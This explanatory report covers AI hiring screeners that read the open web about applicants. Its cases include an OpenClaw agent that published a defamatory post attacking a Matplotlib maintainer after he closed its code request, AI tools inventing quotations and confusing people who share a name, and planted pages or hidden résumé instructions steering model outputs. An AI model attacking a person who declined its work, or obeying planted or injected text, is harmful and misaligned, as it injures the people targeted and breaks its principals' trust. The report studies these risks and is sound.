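# AI hiring screeners that read the open web about applicants

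## How hiring screeners collect and use web material about applicants

An AI hiring screener is software that reads job applications and turns each one into a summary, a score or a place in a ranked list that a recruiter can act on quickly. Many of the newer products run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some of them also gather material that the applicant didn't submit, such as social media accounts, news stories and forum posts. This gathering is called web ingestion, and the profile or summary that the software compiles from the results is called a dossier.

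Recruiters looked applicants up online long before software did it for them. *HR Weeds Out Applicants Through Public Social Searches* (Maurer, 2016) reported a Society for Human Resource Management (SHRM) survey in which 43% of HR professionals screened candidates through public social media or online searches, up from 33% in 2013. The survey also found that more than a third of employers had rejected an applicant in 2015 because of what they saw. A recruiter searching by hand can check only a few names, but may notice that a page is about someone else because the person pictured is twenty years too young. Software can search for every applicant before anyone opens a résumé, so one false page can lead many employers to reject a person without any recruiter having considered whether it is true. People also have a new reason to publish material aimed at the software, either to harm someone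 else or to help themselves. It is far from clear that American consumer-reporting and discrimination laws, most of them decades old, cover these products.

### What a language model does with a web page

Developers build a large language model by training a program on an enormous amount of text until it becomes good at predicting how a passage continues. Further training teaches it to answer questions usefully. The model stores what it has learned about the world in billions of numerical settings, which stay fixed once training ends. That information may be enough to answer questions about a head of state but almost never about a payroll accountant, and a model that answers anyway may invent something plausible.

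Many products therefore add retrieval. Ordinary software searches the web, downloads some of the results and places their text in the model's input, next to the question. The model draws on this text to write its answer, which makes it possible to answer questions about obscure people but also makes the answers depend heavily on which pages the search returned. The model receives a court record, an anonymous post written out of a grudge and the recruiter's own instruction all as text, so a sentence on a web page can sometimes work as a command to the model. This weakness is called prompt injection.

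### From application to rejection

The screening pipeline is everything that happens between an application and a score, rank or rejection. A full pipeline reads the résumé, searches the web, matches the results to the applicant, summarises them, scores and ranks the applicant, and passes the outcome to a person. Many products leave out a step or two. When steps run in sequence, each usually relies on the previous step's output without checking it, so an early mistake can affect many later steps.

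In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe several ways to build a résumé screener. The simplest puts the job requirements and all the résumés into a single input, which they thought would work for a few dozen résumés at most. Another design retrieves only the résumés most similar to the job requirements and has the model summarise those. In another, the model reads each résumé separately and returns a score or a few fixed fields, such as years of experience. The choice affects other applicants, because an instruction hidden in one résumé can lower the ratings of the others if they are all in the same input. If the model reads each résumé separately, the instruction can only improve the rating of the résumé that contains it.

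Screeners can also simply misread an applicant's answer. *Humanless Resources?*, an investigation by the campaign group Privacy International, describes trials of two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, in early 2026. On Talenteria, the testers set a screening question about programming languages, with Java, C++, C#, Python and Javascript as the expected answer. Their test candidates listed Rust, JS, C++, Python and SQL, along with some AI tools. The platform gave the answer one star out of four and marked it as no match, because Java and C# were missing and other languages had appeared. Talenteria replied that it intends such questions for hard requirements like work permits and licences, but the testers had found no such guidance on the setup page.

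The screener then searches the web for the applicant. Manatal, a Talenteria competitor, advertises this step. According to Manatal's *AI Candidate Enrichment*, its engine browses more than 20 social media and public platforms for every new candidate a recruiter adds. The feature is on by default, and according to Manatal's *Enable AI Candidate Profile Enrichment*, only an administrator can change the setting. The main risk is that a search returns what is easy to find, so a single hostile page may make up a large share of the results for someone with a small online presence. This also makes planted content worthwhile, meaning material that somebody puts online so that people or AI systems will find it and believe or obey it.

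Identity matching means deciding whether a page is about the applicant or someone else with the same name, and it is harder when the name is common. According to Manatal's *AI Candidate Profile Enrichment* (2026), the software works from the candidate's name, job title, current company, location and contact details, and shows only accounts it matches with at least 70% confidence. A green dot marks a verified account, and an orange dot marks one that still needs confirming. The recruiter can confirm the account, pick another or record that the candidate has none. This design is sensible as long as recruiters carry out that check.

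The 70% figure is the minimum confidence for displaying an account, so many displayed accounts may have much higher confidence, and the figure does not mean that three in ten are wrong. Only a check against known identities could show whether the confidence estimates are accurate. If two women in the same city are accountants with the same name, and one has never posted anything online, software that matches on name, occupation and place will find only the other woman's account. Because that account fits all three criteria, the software may report high confidence whichever woman applied. Keeping quiet online does not protect an applicant from being matched to someone else's account, and could make such a mistake more likely.

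Summarising web material into a dossier is likely to remove hedges, so "An anonymous post alleges that she stole from a client" could become "dismissed for theft". Some tools also infer traits that the candidate was never asked about. *Employers Turn to AI to Screen Candidates' Social Media* (2026), a note by the American law firm Fisher Phillips, describes products that analyse the language and sentiment of public posts and generate personality assessments, with predictions about traits such as teamwork or adaptability.

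Screeners turn the profile into a numerical score. Privacy International set up ten identical job listings and sent each one an identical CV under a different test name. Talenteria's scores for the identical CVs ranged from 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10 for a legal officer post and from 1.9 to 3.3 for a technologist post. Manatal was more consistent, giving eight of ten identical technologists a 28% match, but its reasoning was no easier to follow. When the testers added proficiency in a United Nations language to the legal officer criteria, the candidate's score rose from 60% to 70%, although the CVs named no language qualification. Both platforms also gave higher scores to CVs written by ChatGPT, which could be due to keyword matching or to self-preference, a model's tendency to overrate text it generated itself.

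These were small trials in free accounts. Talenteria says it has since moved to a newer model and changed its scoring logic; Manatal did not respond. The testers varied the CVs but not the web material, so the results don't measure how much an unfavorable web page would change a score. They do show that a score can shift by more than a point with no change in the applicant.

Such shifts matter when recruiters rank applicants by score. If a recruiter sets the cut-off at 6, the same legal officer passes on one run and fails on another. In a later round, Privacy International tried that cut-off on Talenteria and found that the filter did not work properly. All the technologists had scored below 6, but the platform moved only two of them to the reject folder. Both had scored 2.83, yet the platform did not move others with the same score.

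Vendors and employers both rely on a human reviewer as the last step. Talenteria told Privacy International that it does not intend its product to be the sole basis for a rejection. At the time of the trials, however, recruiters who disagreed with a score on either platform could not change it. Talenteria has since added an override, but the reviewer still starts from the machine's score.

Between March 2025 and January 2026, Britain's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), spoke to some 30 employers about their use of automated hiring tools. ICO's *Key findings* place most of the automation early, before applicants have any contact with a person, in tasks such as scoring and ranking CVs. Some employers believed their tools only supported decisions when the tools might have been making them. The regulator saw the conflict between efficiency and real human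 involvement most clearly at the point of rejection. In one of its examples, a company gets around 10,000 applications for 100 roles, and reviewing 9,900 rejections carefully would use up the time the software was supposed to save. ICO's *Recruitment rewired* notes that the employers took part voluntarily. Firms with something to hide probably stayed away, so practices across employers in general may be worse.

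### Who runs the search

Hiring screeners can follow the same steps under quite different business relationships, and the relationship may matter more legally than the technology. Most of these relationships take one of three forms.

In arrangement A, which social media screening services use, a vendor compiles a dossier on the applicant and sells the employer a report or a score. Fama's *Best Social Media Background Check* describes the product as a review of a person's posts, photos, videos, likes and shares for behaviour that breaks the client's policies. Cyprus Mail's *Your digital past is now part of the job interview* (2026), which draws on a Wall Street Journal article by Callum Borchers, cites Fama as saying it has delivered more than 45 million reports to over 3,600 customers. According to the same article, Fama's rival Ferretly, whose reported clients include Deloitte and Ally Financial,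 scans text, photographs and memes for signs of harassment, violence, prejudice or drug use. Ferretly generally alerts the employer once it is at least 70% confident that the material belongs to the applicant, and the employer decides what to do next.

Online vetting used to be for executives, but falling costs have extended it to customer-facing staff and, in some firms, to much more junior employees. Ferretly's *Digital Footprint Screening & Online Reputation Analysis* advertises coverage of more than 50 platforms with results in under five minutes. Reused usernames can tie an anonymous account to a real name, and according to 4 Corner Resources (2026), a staffing firm, so can facial recognition on a profile photo. Some clients pay for continuous monitoring after the hire. Deleting everything may also draw scrutiny, since the verification company RefAssured is developing software to flag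 applicants whose online presence looks suspiciously thin. Applicants suing the match-score company Eightfold allege that it collects social media profiles, but the company told Kulp (2026), in *Job seekers are suing an AI hiring tool used by Microsoft*, that it does not scrape them.

In arrangement B, the employer licenses software and runs it on its own applicants, with its own settings and searches. Manatal is the clearest example. The recruiter presses a button or leaves the automatic setting on, and the accounts appear in a tab of the candidate's file. Everything stays in the employer's system, and no outside firm signs a report. The distinction from A is not sharp, though, because the vendor's engine still browses the platforms and the vendor's formula matches accounts to applicants. An applicant's lawyer would want to describe Manatal's role as close to A, while the vendor's lawyer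 would want to describe it as the employer's tool.

Arrangement C needs no hiring product. A recruiter opens a general chatbot with web search, types in a name and asks what is known about the person. The chatbot searches, matches and summarises in a single reply. The recruiter sees no orange dot or confidence floor, the chatbot's maker may not know the question is about a job, and the employer may keep no record that anyone asked.

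All three differ from sourcing, where recruiters look for people who have not applied. Web collection is well established in sourcing. The ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) reports that some of the tools it audited in 2023 and 2024 had scraped and combined information from millions of people's profiles on job sites and social media. Recruiters used the resulting databases to market vacancies. The audits are evidence that the raw material exists in bulk, but they excluded generative AI tools, so they provide little evidence of how a language model would use that material when screening an applicant.

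### How many employers do this

The best recent survey of AI use in HR is *The State of AI in HR 2026*, for which SHRM questioned its panel of HR professionals in December 2025. The HR function used AI in 39% of their organisations, and 27% used AI in recruiting. Among organisations with at least 5,000 employees, 60% had AI somewhere in HR, compared with 33% of those with fewer than 100. Because big employers handle many applications, an applicant's chance of encountering AI in recruiting is probably higher than 27%. However, SHRM gives the number of respondents as 1,908 in one place and 1,722 in another, did not weight the answers, and lists résumé parsing among the common uses without a separate percentage.

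Companies that sell hiring software or résumé services publish much higher but inconsistent figures. Resume Genius' *AI Impact on Hiring 2026* (2026) reports from a June survey that 87% of American hiring managers use AI somewhere in recruitment and 58% use it to screen résumés. Bramwell's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* summarises an earlier survey for the same company, in which the figures were 79% and 35%. The 23-point difference in résumé screening within months probably reflects different wording or respondents rather than a real rise. The broader question, about AI use anywhere in recruitment, also counts managers who only have a chatbot draft the job advertisement. Hirevue's *2026 Global AI in Hiring Report* (2026) reports that 77% of HR teams use AI regularly. In a survey by the résumé site MyPerfectResume, reported in WICPA's *73% of employers say they use AI in hiring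 decisions, survey finds* (2026), 65% of hiring managers agreed that AI rejects applicants before a human looks at them. That last figure may be unreliable, because the company sells to worried job seekers.

In Britain, the ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) cites an Institute of Student Employers survey in which 70% of employers expected to increase their use of AI and automation in recruitment over five years. The figure does not measure current use.

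The evidence on online vetting is older than it looks. The usual claim is that 70% of employers check candidates' social media. Fisher Phillips repeated it in February 2026 as a fact about "now", and Georgia CEO's *44% of Working Americans See Active Personal Social Media Presence as Career* (2025) ran it without a date. The figure appears to come from a series of polls for the job site CareerBuilder. Security Magazine's *70 Percent Of Employers Check Candidates' Social Media Profiles* (2018) reported that year's result, from a sample of more than 1,000 managers and HR staff, as level with the year before. Of those who checked, 57% had found something that led them not to hire. Ferretly, which has good reason to favor the 70% figure, acknowledges in *The most-quoted statistic about online conduct and hiring is nine years old* that it dates from early 2017 and that nobody has run a major employer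 study of social media background checks since 2020.

Later vendor polls at least point the same way. One by ResumeBuilder, described in Allwork.Space's *Be Careful What You Post Online* (2023), found that 74% of hiring managers screened through social media. But employers' checking habits vary widely. An undated Harris Poll in Schooley Mitchell's *Should you be screening your applicants' social media?* also put the share of employers who check at 70%, but only 17% researched every candidate. If software means a search takes almost no effort, one would expect the 17% in particular to grow.

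None of this measures how many employers use AI to look up applicants. HR Tech Feed's *Survey* gives the nearest figure, from an August 2025 poll by the résumé site Resume.org of 1,399 workers who knew their company's hiring practices. It found that 57% of the companies used AI in hiring and 63% of those used it for "researching applicants", or about 36% of the whole sample. The phrase could mean a Ferretly report, a Manatal tab or a name typed into ChatGPT. There is almost no data on arrangement C alone. It is free and takes a minute, so it probably isn't rare, but that is a guess.

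### One applicant, three arrangements

Anna Martin, an invented applicant, is a 52-year-old payroll accountant in Denver with a long, clean record. She wrote her résumé herself and has little online beyond a bare LinkedIn profile. Two years ago, somebody posted a page on an anonymous complaints site falsely stating that Anna Martin, a Denver accountant, lost her job for stealing from a client. Another Anna Martin, a bookkeeper in a nearby suburb, posts a good deal under her own name and is often rude about politicians.

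Suppose the employer buys a report, as in arrangement A. The vendor's software searches well beyond the big social networks and finds the complaints page. Name, trade and city all agree, so the match clears the 70% threshold, and the page really is about her. But the confidence figure measures only whether the page is about her, not whether she stole anything. The bookkeeper's posts may clear the threshold too. The employer must then decide what to do with an accusation of theft and perhaps a few flagged insults, though it at least has them in a document that the vendor produced.

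Under arrangement B, the outcome depends largely on what the licensed software searches. A product like Manatal's looks for the candidate's own accounts, so it would probably miss the complaints page. The harm, if any, would probably come from attaching the bookkeeper's account with an orange dot that nobody clears. Software that the employer had set to search the open web would also find the accusation. The model might then include it in a summary and lower Anna's score, all inside the employer's own system. If that put her on page nine when the recruiter sorted 300 applicants by score, the recruiter might not see her application.

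In arrangement C, she is on a shortlist of five when a recruiter types her name and city into a chatbot. The search finds the LinkedIn profile, the bookkeeper and the complaints page. The reply may repeat the theft accusation as fact, correctly attribute it to an anonymous post, leave it out, or merge the two women into one person. It may also differ if the recruiter asks again the next day. She gets a polite form letter. A week later, the recruiter may not remember which page gave the bad impression.

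## The AI agent that published an attack on a Matplotlib maintainer

Anna Martin and the page accusing her of theft are fictional, but in February 2026 an AI agent published an attack on a real person that gave his full name. An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that can take many steps in a row without anyone approving each one. The target, Scott Shambaugh, is an engineer and a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. Maintainers decide which proposed changes go into the software. The main account of the incident is The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), the first of four posts with that title on Shambaugh's blog.

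Matplotlib gets about 130 million downloads a month. Its maintainers had been receiving a surge of poor code written with AI, so they required a human who understood the change to take responsibility for any new contribution. The agent went by MJ Rathbun and ran on OpenClaw, a program that people install on their own computers. According to *OpenClaw and Moltbook* (Binns, 2026), a single developer, Peter Steinberger, built OpenClaw.

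Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026), the agent's own log, describes what happened. The agent replaced one Python function with a faster equivalent in three places and measured a drop in running time from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds, or 36%. It submitted the change on GitHub, the site where Matplotlib's developers share code. Shambaugh closed the request, saying the issue was for human contributors. The agent then searched his record on the project and found that Matplotlib had accepted at least seven of his own performance improvements, including one with a speedup of only 25%. It published a post on its website accusing him of hypocrisy and prejudice, and linked to it in a comment on the closed request. Willison (2026) reproduced the comment, which ended "Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib." According to the log, all this took two hours, and the lessons listed at the end include "Research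 is weaponizable".

The post, about 1,100 words long, blamed the refusal on ego and insecurity, and Shambaugh says it presented invented details as fact. It also left out why he had reserved the task for people. In his second post, Shambaugh explained that he had found the speedup himself and had spent longer writing it up than the fix would have taken, so that a beginner could learn by making the fix. The maintainers later decided that the gain was too fragile and varied too much between machines, so they wouldn't have merged the code from anyone.

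Several hours after the attack, the agent apologised for being "inappropriate and personal", according to a news report reposted in MishTalk's *AI bot gets mad at human for rejecting its code*. The attack stayed online, and the agent kept submitting code to other projects.

### How much the operator had to do with it

The agent's operator came forward anonymously six days later. In a statement that Shambaugh reproduced in his fourth post on The Shamblog, the operator called the agent a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. The operator switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing. The operator had told it to schedule its own tasks and to blog often about its work, which meant the operator didn't have to read messages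 from it.

The operator supervised the agent mostly through replies of five to ten words. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". When it reported the bad reaction to the attack, the operator told it to "act more professional". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it was published. One sentence in the operator's statement reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but this is much more likely to be missing a "not" than to be a confession. The operator didn't explain why the agent kept running for six days after the attack. The operator's apology was conditional. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes it as beginning "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you".

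The operator also released the agent's personality file, SOUL.md, a page of plain English that OpenClaw gives the model at the start of each session. It opens by calling the agent a "scientific programming God". It tells the agent to have strong opinions, to "call things out", to champion free speech and not to "stand down" when it is right. It doesn't mention retaliation, and its "only real rule" begins "Don't be an asshole". Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was. It contains none of the elaborate tricks people use to get a model past its safety training.

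The file also includes an invitation for the agent to rewrite it. The operator did not know when the lines about standing down and free speech were added, but guessed that it was during the agent's early time on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Some lines have human spelling mistakes, while others read like AI text. The operator may have written the agent's combative character, or the agent may have created it by editing the file.

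Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human wrote it or prompted it by hand in a chat session. Activity records that he analysed in his third post on The Shamblog show the agent working at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours. The attack appeared eight hours in. A person typing by hand could hardly have kept up that pace for 59 hours, and the speed of the research and writing also suggests that software did the work.

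The records are much weaker evidence against a directed attack. The operator could have sent a one-line instruction at any point in those 59 hours without leaving a trace on GitHub. The agent later published a copy of SOUL.md that matches the operator's except for some missing lines at the end, but the operator could post to the agent's blog, so the two copies don't independently confirm each other. The apology and the absence of further attacks count against a deliberate troll. Even so, 20% may be a little low, since much of the evidence against a directed attack comes from an anonymous person with strong reason to play down their part.

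Before the operator came forward, 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* said there was no way of knowing whether MJ Rathbun was an autonomous agent or a human pretending to be one. That doubt was reasonable at the time. Shambaugh himself cites an early Tsinghua University estimate that humans posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook.

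Who decided to publish the page makes little difference to a job applicant, because a screener that finds it gets the same text regardless.

### The invented quotations in Ars Technica

On Friday, February 13, the technology site Ars Technica covered the affair and attributed sentences to Shambaugh's blog that sounded like him but that he had never written. In one, he supposedly warned that inaccurate content could become part of "a persistent public record". Shambaugh then used nearly the same phrase to complain about the fake quotation, so anyone who later searches for those words will find a real statement of his.

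Shambaugh's blog blocks AI scrapers, and he guessed that the reporters had asked a chatbot for quotations from a page it couldn't open. Benj Edwards, who co-wrote the article, gave a different explanation. In a statement quoted in Pixel Envy's *An Ars Technica Reporter Blamed A.I. Tools for Fabricating Quotes*, he said he had tried an experimental tool, based on Anthropic's Claude Code, to extract passages word for word. The tool refused because the post described harassment, so he pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why. He told readers on Bluesky that he was ill and rushing, and ended up using ChatGPT's paraphrase as a direct quotation.

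If Edwards is right, ChatGPT had Shambaugh's words in its input, and a reporter who specialised in AI still published different words. An AI screener could likewise find the correct page and summarise it inaccurately. A recruiter who reads a dossier without opening its sources runs the same risk as Edwards, and probably has less reason to be suspicious.

Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026), dated February 15, admitted that the article contained "fabricated quotations generated by an AI tool" and said the failure appeared to be isolated. 404 Media says the article was taken down the same Friday, but TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* says it came down two days later, when the note replaced it. Ars Technica dismissed Edwards later that month, as Futurism's *Drawing Lines* confirmed.

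Shambaugh thought this part of the story showed accountability working. Readers knew which publication and reporter to blame, and both apologised within days. But some people took the retraction to mean that the underlying story was false, so Shambaugh asked Ars Technica to restore the text with a clear statement of what was wrong with it.

### Would an employer's chatbot side with the agent?

In his first post, Shambaugh wondered whether ChatGPT, if HR at his next job asked it to review his application, would find the agent's post, "sympathize with a fellow AI" and report that he was a prejudiced hypocrite. PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request* reprints the question. This is arrangement C, in which a recruiter asks a general chatbot about a named applicant. For his fear to come true as he put it, the chatbot would have to retrieve the post, treat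 its claims as true, and favor the agent because both are AI.

A hiring tool could quite plausibly retrieve the post. The agent put Shambaugh's full name in the title, published on an open website and linked to the post from a busy project, and many people found it. But nobody has shown a hiring tool returning the page. When Shambaugh asked several chatbots to research the case, the chat often aborted, which he blamed on safety filters. Two commenters on his blog suggested instead that people had covered the agent's GitHub pages with a string of characters that makes Anthropic's models refuse to continue. If so, a recruiter who asked one of those models about Shambaugh might have got an error instead of the agent's accusation.

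Shambaugh's fame also makes him an unusual test case. A search for his name now returns news stories that describe him as the victim, and these would probably outweigh the attack in a sensible summary. He knew at once that he was dealing with an agent and had the time and skill to publish a rebuttal the next day. A search for someone like the payroll accountant would have returned only the attack and a bare LinkedIn profile.

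There is some evidence that human readers believed the post. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, generally where someone had linked directly to the agent's blog instead of to his account or the full discussion. This is a rough count by the person under attack, and some commenters may have sided with the agent only because they held the respectable opinion that projects should judge code on its merits, which doesn't require believing anything false about Shambaugh. Still, the pattern suggests that the page a reader sees first matters a good deal. A language model that retrieves only the attack would be in a similar position to those commenters, but this incident didn't test whether it would be as easily persuaded.

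The incident is not evidence that a chatbot would favor the agent as a fellow AI. The operator kept switching models, so it isn't clear which one wrote the attack, and an employer's chatbot could easily run on a different one. Researchers have measured self-preference in the scoring of résumés, but preferring a certain kind of prose is different from favoring whoever wrote it. A chatbot with no sympathy for the agent would damage an application just as much if it found the post and repeated its claims without mentioning where they came from.

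Shambaugh is not known to have lost a job or had an application rejected because of the attack. He reports neither in his follow-up posts, where he says his rebuttal has worked "for now", and the coverage by PC Gamer, 404 Media and The Decoder mentions neither. A later profile, Actuarial Review's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, still describes him as an engineer and Matplotlib maintainer. This is weak reassurance, because rejected applicants rarely learn what a recruiter read. Edwards is the only person known to have lost a job over the affair.

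### Who could answer for the post

A person in Shambaugh's position cannot collect damages from software, so they have to look for someone behind it. The obvious candidate is the operator, who gave the agent its accounts, told it to blog and told it to answer critics without asking. Under American defamation law, a private person generally has to show that the publisher was at least negligent about a false statement of fact. An operator could argue that they never saw the post. The plaintiff could reply that letting a machine publish unread text about named people is itself negligent, but it is uncertain whether a court would agree. Courts would probably treat "insecure" or "prejudiced" as opinion, which the law protects, so a claim would have to rest on the invented details.

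The agent's account posted a comment arguing that the operator bore less responsibility because the advice to stop arguing with maintainers came only after the attack. Shambaugh advised against reading much into the comment, which was confused about who had deployed the agent. The late advice looks more like a reason to blame the operator than an excuse.

A claim against a developer would be harder. OpenClaw's standard personality file tells an agent to have opinions and to revise the file as it learns, but the operator's version went further. Steinberger also had no say in what the agent posted. The company whose model generated the text could also be sued, if anyone could identify it. However, the defendants in the defamation suits over chatbot answers ran the chatbots themselves, whereas here a stranger was using the model through other software.

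GitHub hosted the agent's website. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, generally protects American hosts from liability for what their users publish, but a host can still remove a page under its own rules. Shambaugh asked GitHub to keep the account as a public record of what had happened, which probably means that search engines can still find the attack.

This leaves the operator, whose name is unknown. In the United States, a plaintiff can sue an unnamed defendant and ask a court to make the host hand over account details. Many courts first want evidence that the claim is sound, and the details may lead only to a disposable email address. The expense is unlikely to be worth it for someone who can't prove that they lost a job because of the post. Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location but kept them to himself because he didn't want a witch hunt. He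 asked the operator to shut the agent down, and activity on its GitHub account stopped. He has called for rules that would identify AI agents, make their owners traceable and hold operators liable, and that platforms would have to enforce.

Running such an agent no longer takes any technical skill. United Nations University's *The Lobster in the Machine* says that earlier agent frameworks required programming, but that by March 2026 anyone who could type a WhatsApp message could use OpenClaw. As of late 2026, agents that browse the web and act through their users' accounts are ordinary consumer products. It is unclear how many of them can publish, since that depends on which accounts people connect. There also doesn't seem to be a well-known list of incidents. On November 14, Matias (2026) asked on Mastodon whether anyone was collecting examples of agents used for harassment, and said that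 both deliberate and unintentional cases were likely to become more common. The post linked to Shambaugh's case, which was then nine months old.

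## When AI search tools repeat false claims about named people

There is no sign that Scott Shambaugh lost any work over the Matplotlib agent's post, but the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac lost a booking over something an AI system wrote, though nobody had meant to harm him. In December 2025, the Sipekne'katik First Nation, north of Halifax in Nova Scotia, cancelled a concert he was due to headline on the 19th. The organisers had read an AI Overview about him, the machine-written summary that often appears above Google's search results. According to iNFOnews' *AI-generated content wrongly accuses fiddler Ashley MacIsaac of being sex offender*, the summary falsely said he had been convicted of sexual assault, internet luring and attempting to assault a minor, and was on the national sex offender registry.

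The First Nation apologised publicly once it learned of the error. In *AI misinformation leads to ‘mistaken identity,’ concert cancellation*, Godin quotes its statement, in which it blamed "incorrect information generated through an AI-assisted search". MacIsaac accepted the apology but didn't reschedule at once, because people had shared the claim so widely that he doubted the truth could spread as far within a week. He later said he had been afraid to go on stage at another show a few days after he found out.

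This comes close to a hiring harm. An organisation deciding whether to work with MacIsaac looked him up, believed what it read and dropped him. This is nearly arrangement C, but with a search engine in place of a chatbot, and whoever typed his name may not have meant to consult an AI. MacIsaac had advantages that a job applicant would lack. The organisers told him what they had read, and he was famous enough for the national press to correct it within days.

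### How the summary mixed up two men

MacIsaac says the claims came from online articles about another man in Atlantic Canada with the same last name. Godin's report places that man in Newfoundland. Google hasn't explained the error in detail, so MacIsaac's account is the best available. If it is right, the articles may have been accurate, and the mistake was in matching them to him. Google's system apparently gave more weight to the shared surname and region than to the men's different provinces and biographies, or to three decades of press coverage of MacIsaac, whose only real run-in with the law was a marijuana charge in 2001.

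Matching people by name is hard even with good records. *Beyond coauthorship* (2026), a study of transportation researchers, examined 372 pairs of author records that simpler rules had failed to merge. Each pair shared a surname, a first initial and at least two coauthors. Two Anthropic models, Haiku and Sonnet, used paper titles, journals and coauthors' names to judge whether each pair was one person. They agreed on only 157 pairs (42%), and in 96 of those both were unsure. Sonnet judged another 117 pairs to be the same person when Haiku did not. These were the hard cases that remained, so the agreement rate doesn't carry over to ordinary names. But two accountants with the same name in one city are also a hard case, and a screener that uses only one model can't detect that another would have disagreed.

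An AI summary can also identify the right person but get their role in events wrong. James Keene, whose story became the Apple TV series *Black Bird*, describes himself as a former FBI operative. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports his allegation that AI Overviews described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women. The series is about his attempt to get a confession from a suspected serial killer, so the software may have given him the other man's sentence. One answer cited Wikipedia for the life sentence, but Keene says the Wikipedia article didn't contain that claim. An Australian mayor threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 over a similar error. *AI Gossip* (2025) recounts that ChatGPT had described him as a convicted briber who went to prison, when he had in fact helped to expose the bribery. Two cases don't establish a pattern, but an accountant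 who once reported a theft has some reason to worry that an AI summary will wrongly say they committed it.

### Planting a false page on purpose

In early 2026, Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, tested how easily a person could cause such an error deliberately. He described the test in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. Germain published a page titled "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his own website, which gets little traffic. It ranked him first, based on a South Dakota contest he had invented. Some of the others listed were real reporters who had given permission, and the rest were made up. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google's AI were repeating the ranking as fact. He also invented some traffic police who were good at Hula-Hooping. When his interviewer searched for them during the recording, an AI Overview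 described the achievements of a nonexistent Sergeant Danny Chen of Portland.

Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that hardly anyone searches for hot-dog-eating journalists, which made the topic easy to dominate. That is a fair reason to doubt that someone could rewrite a head of state's biography the same way, but it doesn't apply to a payroll accountant, since hardly anyone has written about her either.

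Chatbots may be more careful with an accusation of theft than with Germain's claims, which were silly and flattering. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) provides a little evidence for this. It reports that the developers of an open model tried to get it to invent a lawsuit against a private person or to give a wrong biography that would still identify them. The model refused in the vast majority of cases, though results varied a good deal with the language and the name. However, this tested only what the model makes up by itself. A model could easily be less cautious about reporting an accusation from a planted page, which gives it something to cite, than about inventing one.

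Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider tried and failed to take Germain's title with a page about a later contest in Paris. Germain thinks he won because other pages had by then repeated his claim, including his own BBC article explaining that it was false. If so, publishing a rebuttal may make AI tools more likely to repeat an accusation. Google and OpenAI told Germain that they knew about the problem and were working on it, so the trick may no longer work as well.

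### What models do when sources disagree

Researchers have run more careful versions of Germain's test. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) built four invented worlds out of 15,476 articles on 77 websites, so that no model could have learned the answers in training. They asked six OpenAI models 587 questions, ten times each, and let them search and read without limit. They repeated this with one false article at the top of the first search results. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, o3's from 48.4% to 16.7% and GPT-4o's from 27.2% to 3.8%.

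The true answer was still available, usually in several independent articles, while the false answer typically appeared in only one. Yet the models searched little more when the false article was present. GPT-5 averaged 6.61 searches and page reads per question with it and 6.45 without it. The models also stayed confident when they were wrong. People using the same search tool scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it, though the sample was small and came from one world.

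All six models are old, and they ran without any special instructions about weighing sources, so the 18% figure is not a forecast for a current product. Shah and Ozgur also made sure that the false claim appeared first in the search results. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) reports a smaller effect in a more realistic setting, using 460 questions about health supplements adapted from Reddit. Tampering with a single user-editable page led to a fake compound being recommended in 10% of reports. However, the invented worlds contained articles that contradicted the false claim, which made it easier to reject than a real claim about Anna Martin would be, since nobody has written a page stating that she did not steal from a client.

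If other pages contradict a false claim, the model has to choose which version to use. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models pairs of tables about invented people, buildings and companies. The tables in each pair disagreed on one fact, such as a date of birth, and each named an invented source. Eleven of the 13 models preferred information from government agencies and newspapers to information from private individuals and social media accounts. This preference is sensible and would help an applicant whose court record contradicts an anonymous post.

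But repetition could reverse this order. When the researchers showed the social media account's table twice, naming the same account both times, every model came to favor the account over the government agency, with an average shift of about 30 percentage points. The shift was about 34 points when two different accounts each had a table, but only about 6 when both accounts were named above a single table. The models were therefore responding mainly to repeated text, and much less to the number of accounts behind it. Someone with a grudge could exploit this by posting the same accusation on several complaints sites.

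Telling the models to consider credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original order. Retraining one small model, combined with an instruction about credibility, cut the effect of repetition by up to 79.2%. Most models rarely chose "Can't be answered", although nothing in the tables settled the question. Schuster and colleagues had the models pick an answer without reasoning step by step, and a model that reasons first might do better.

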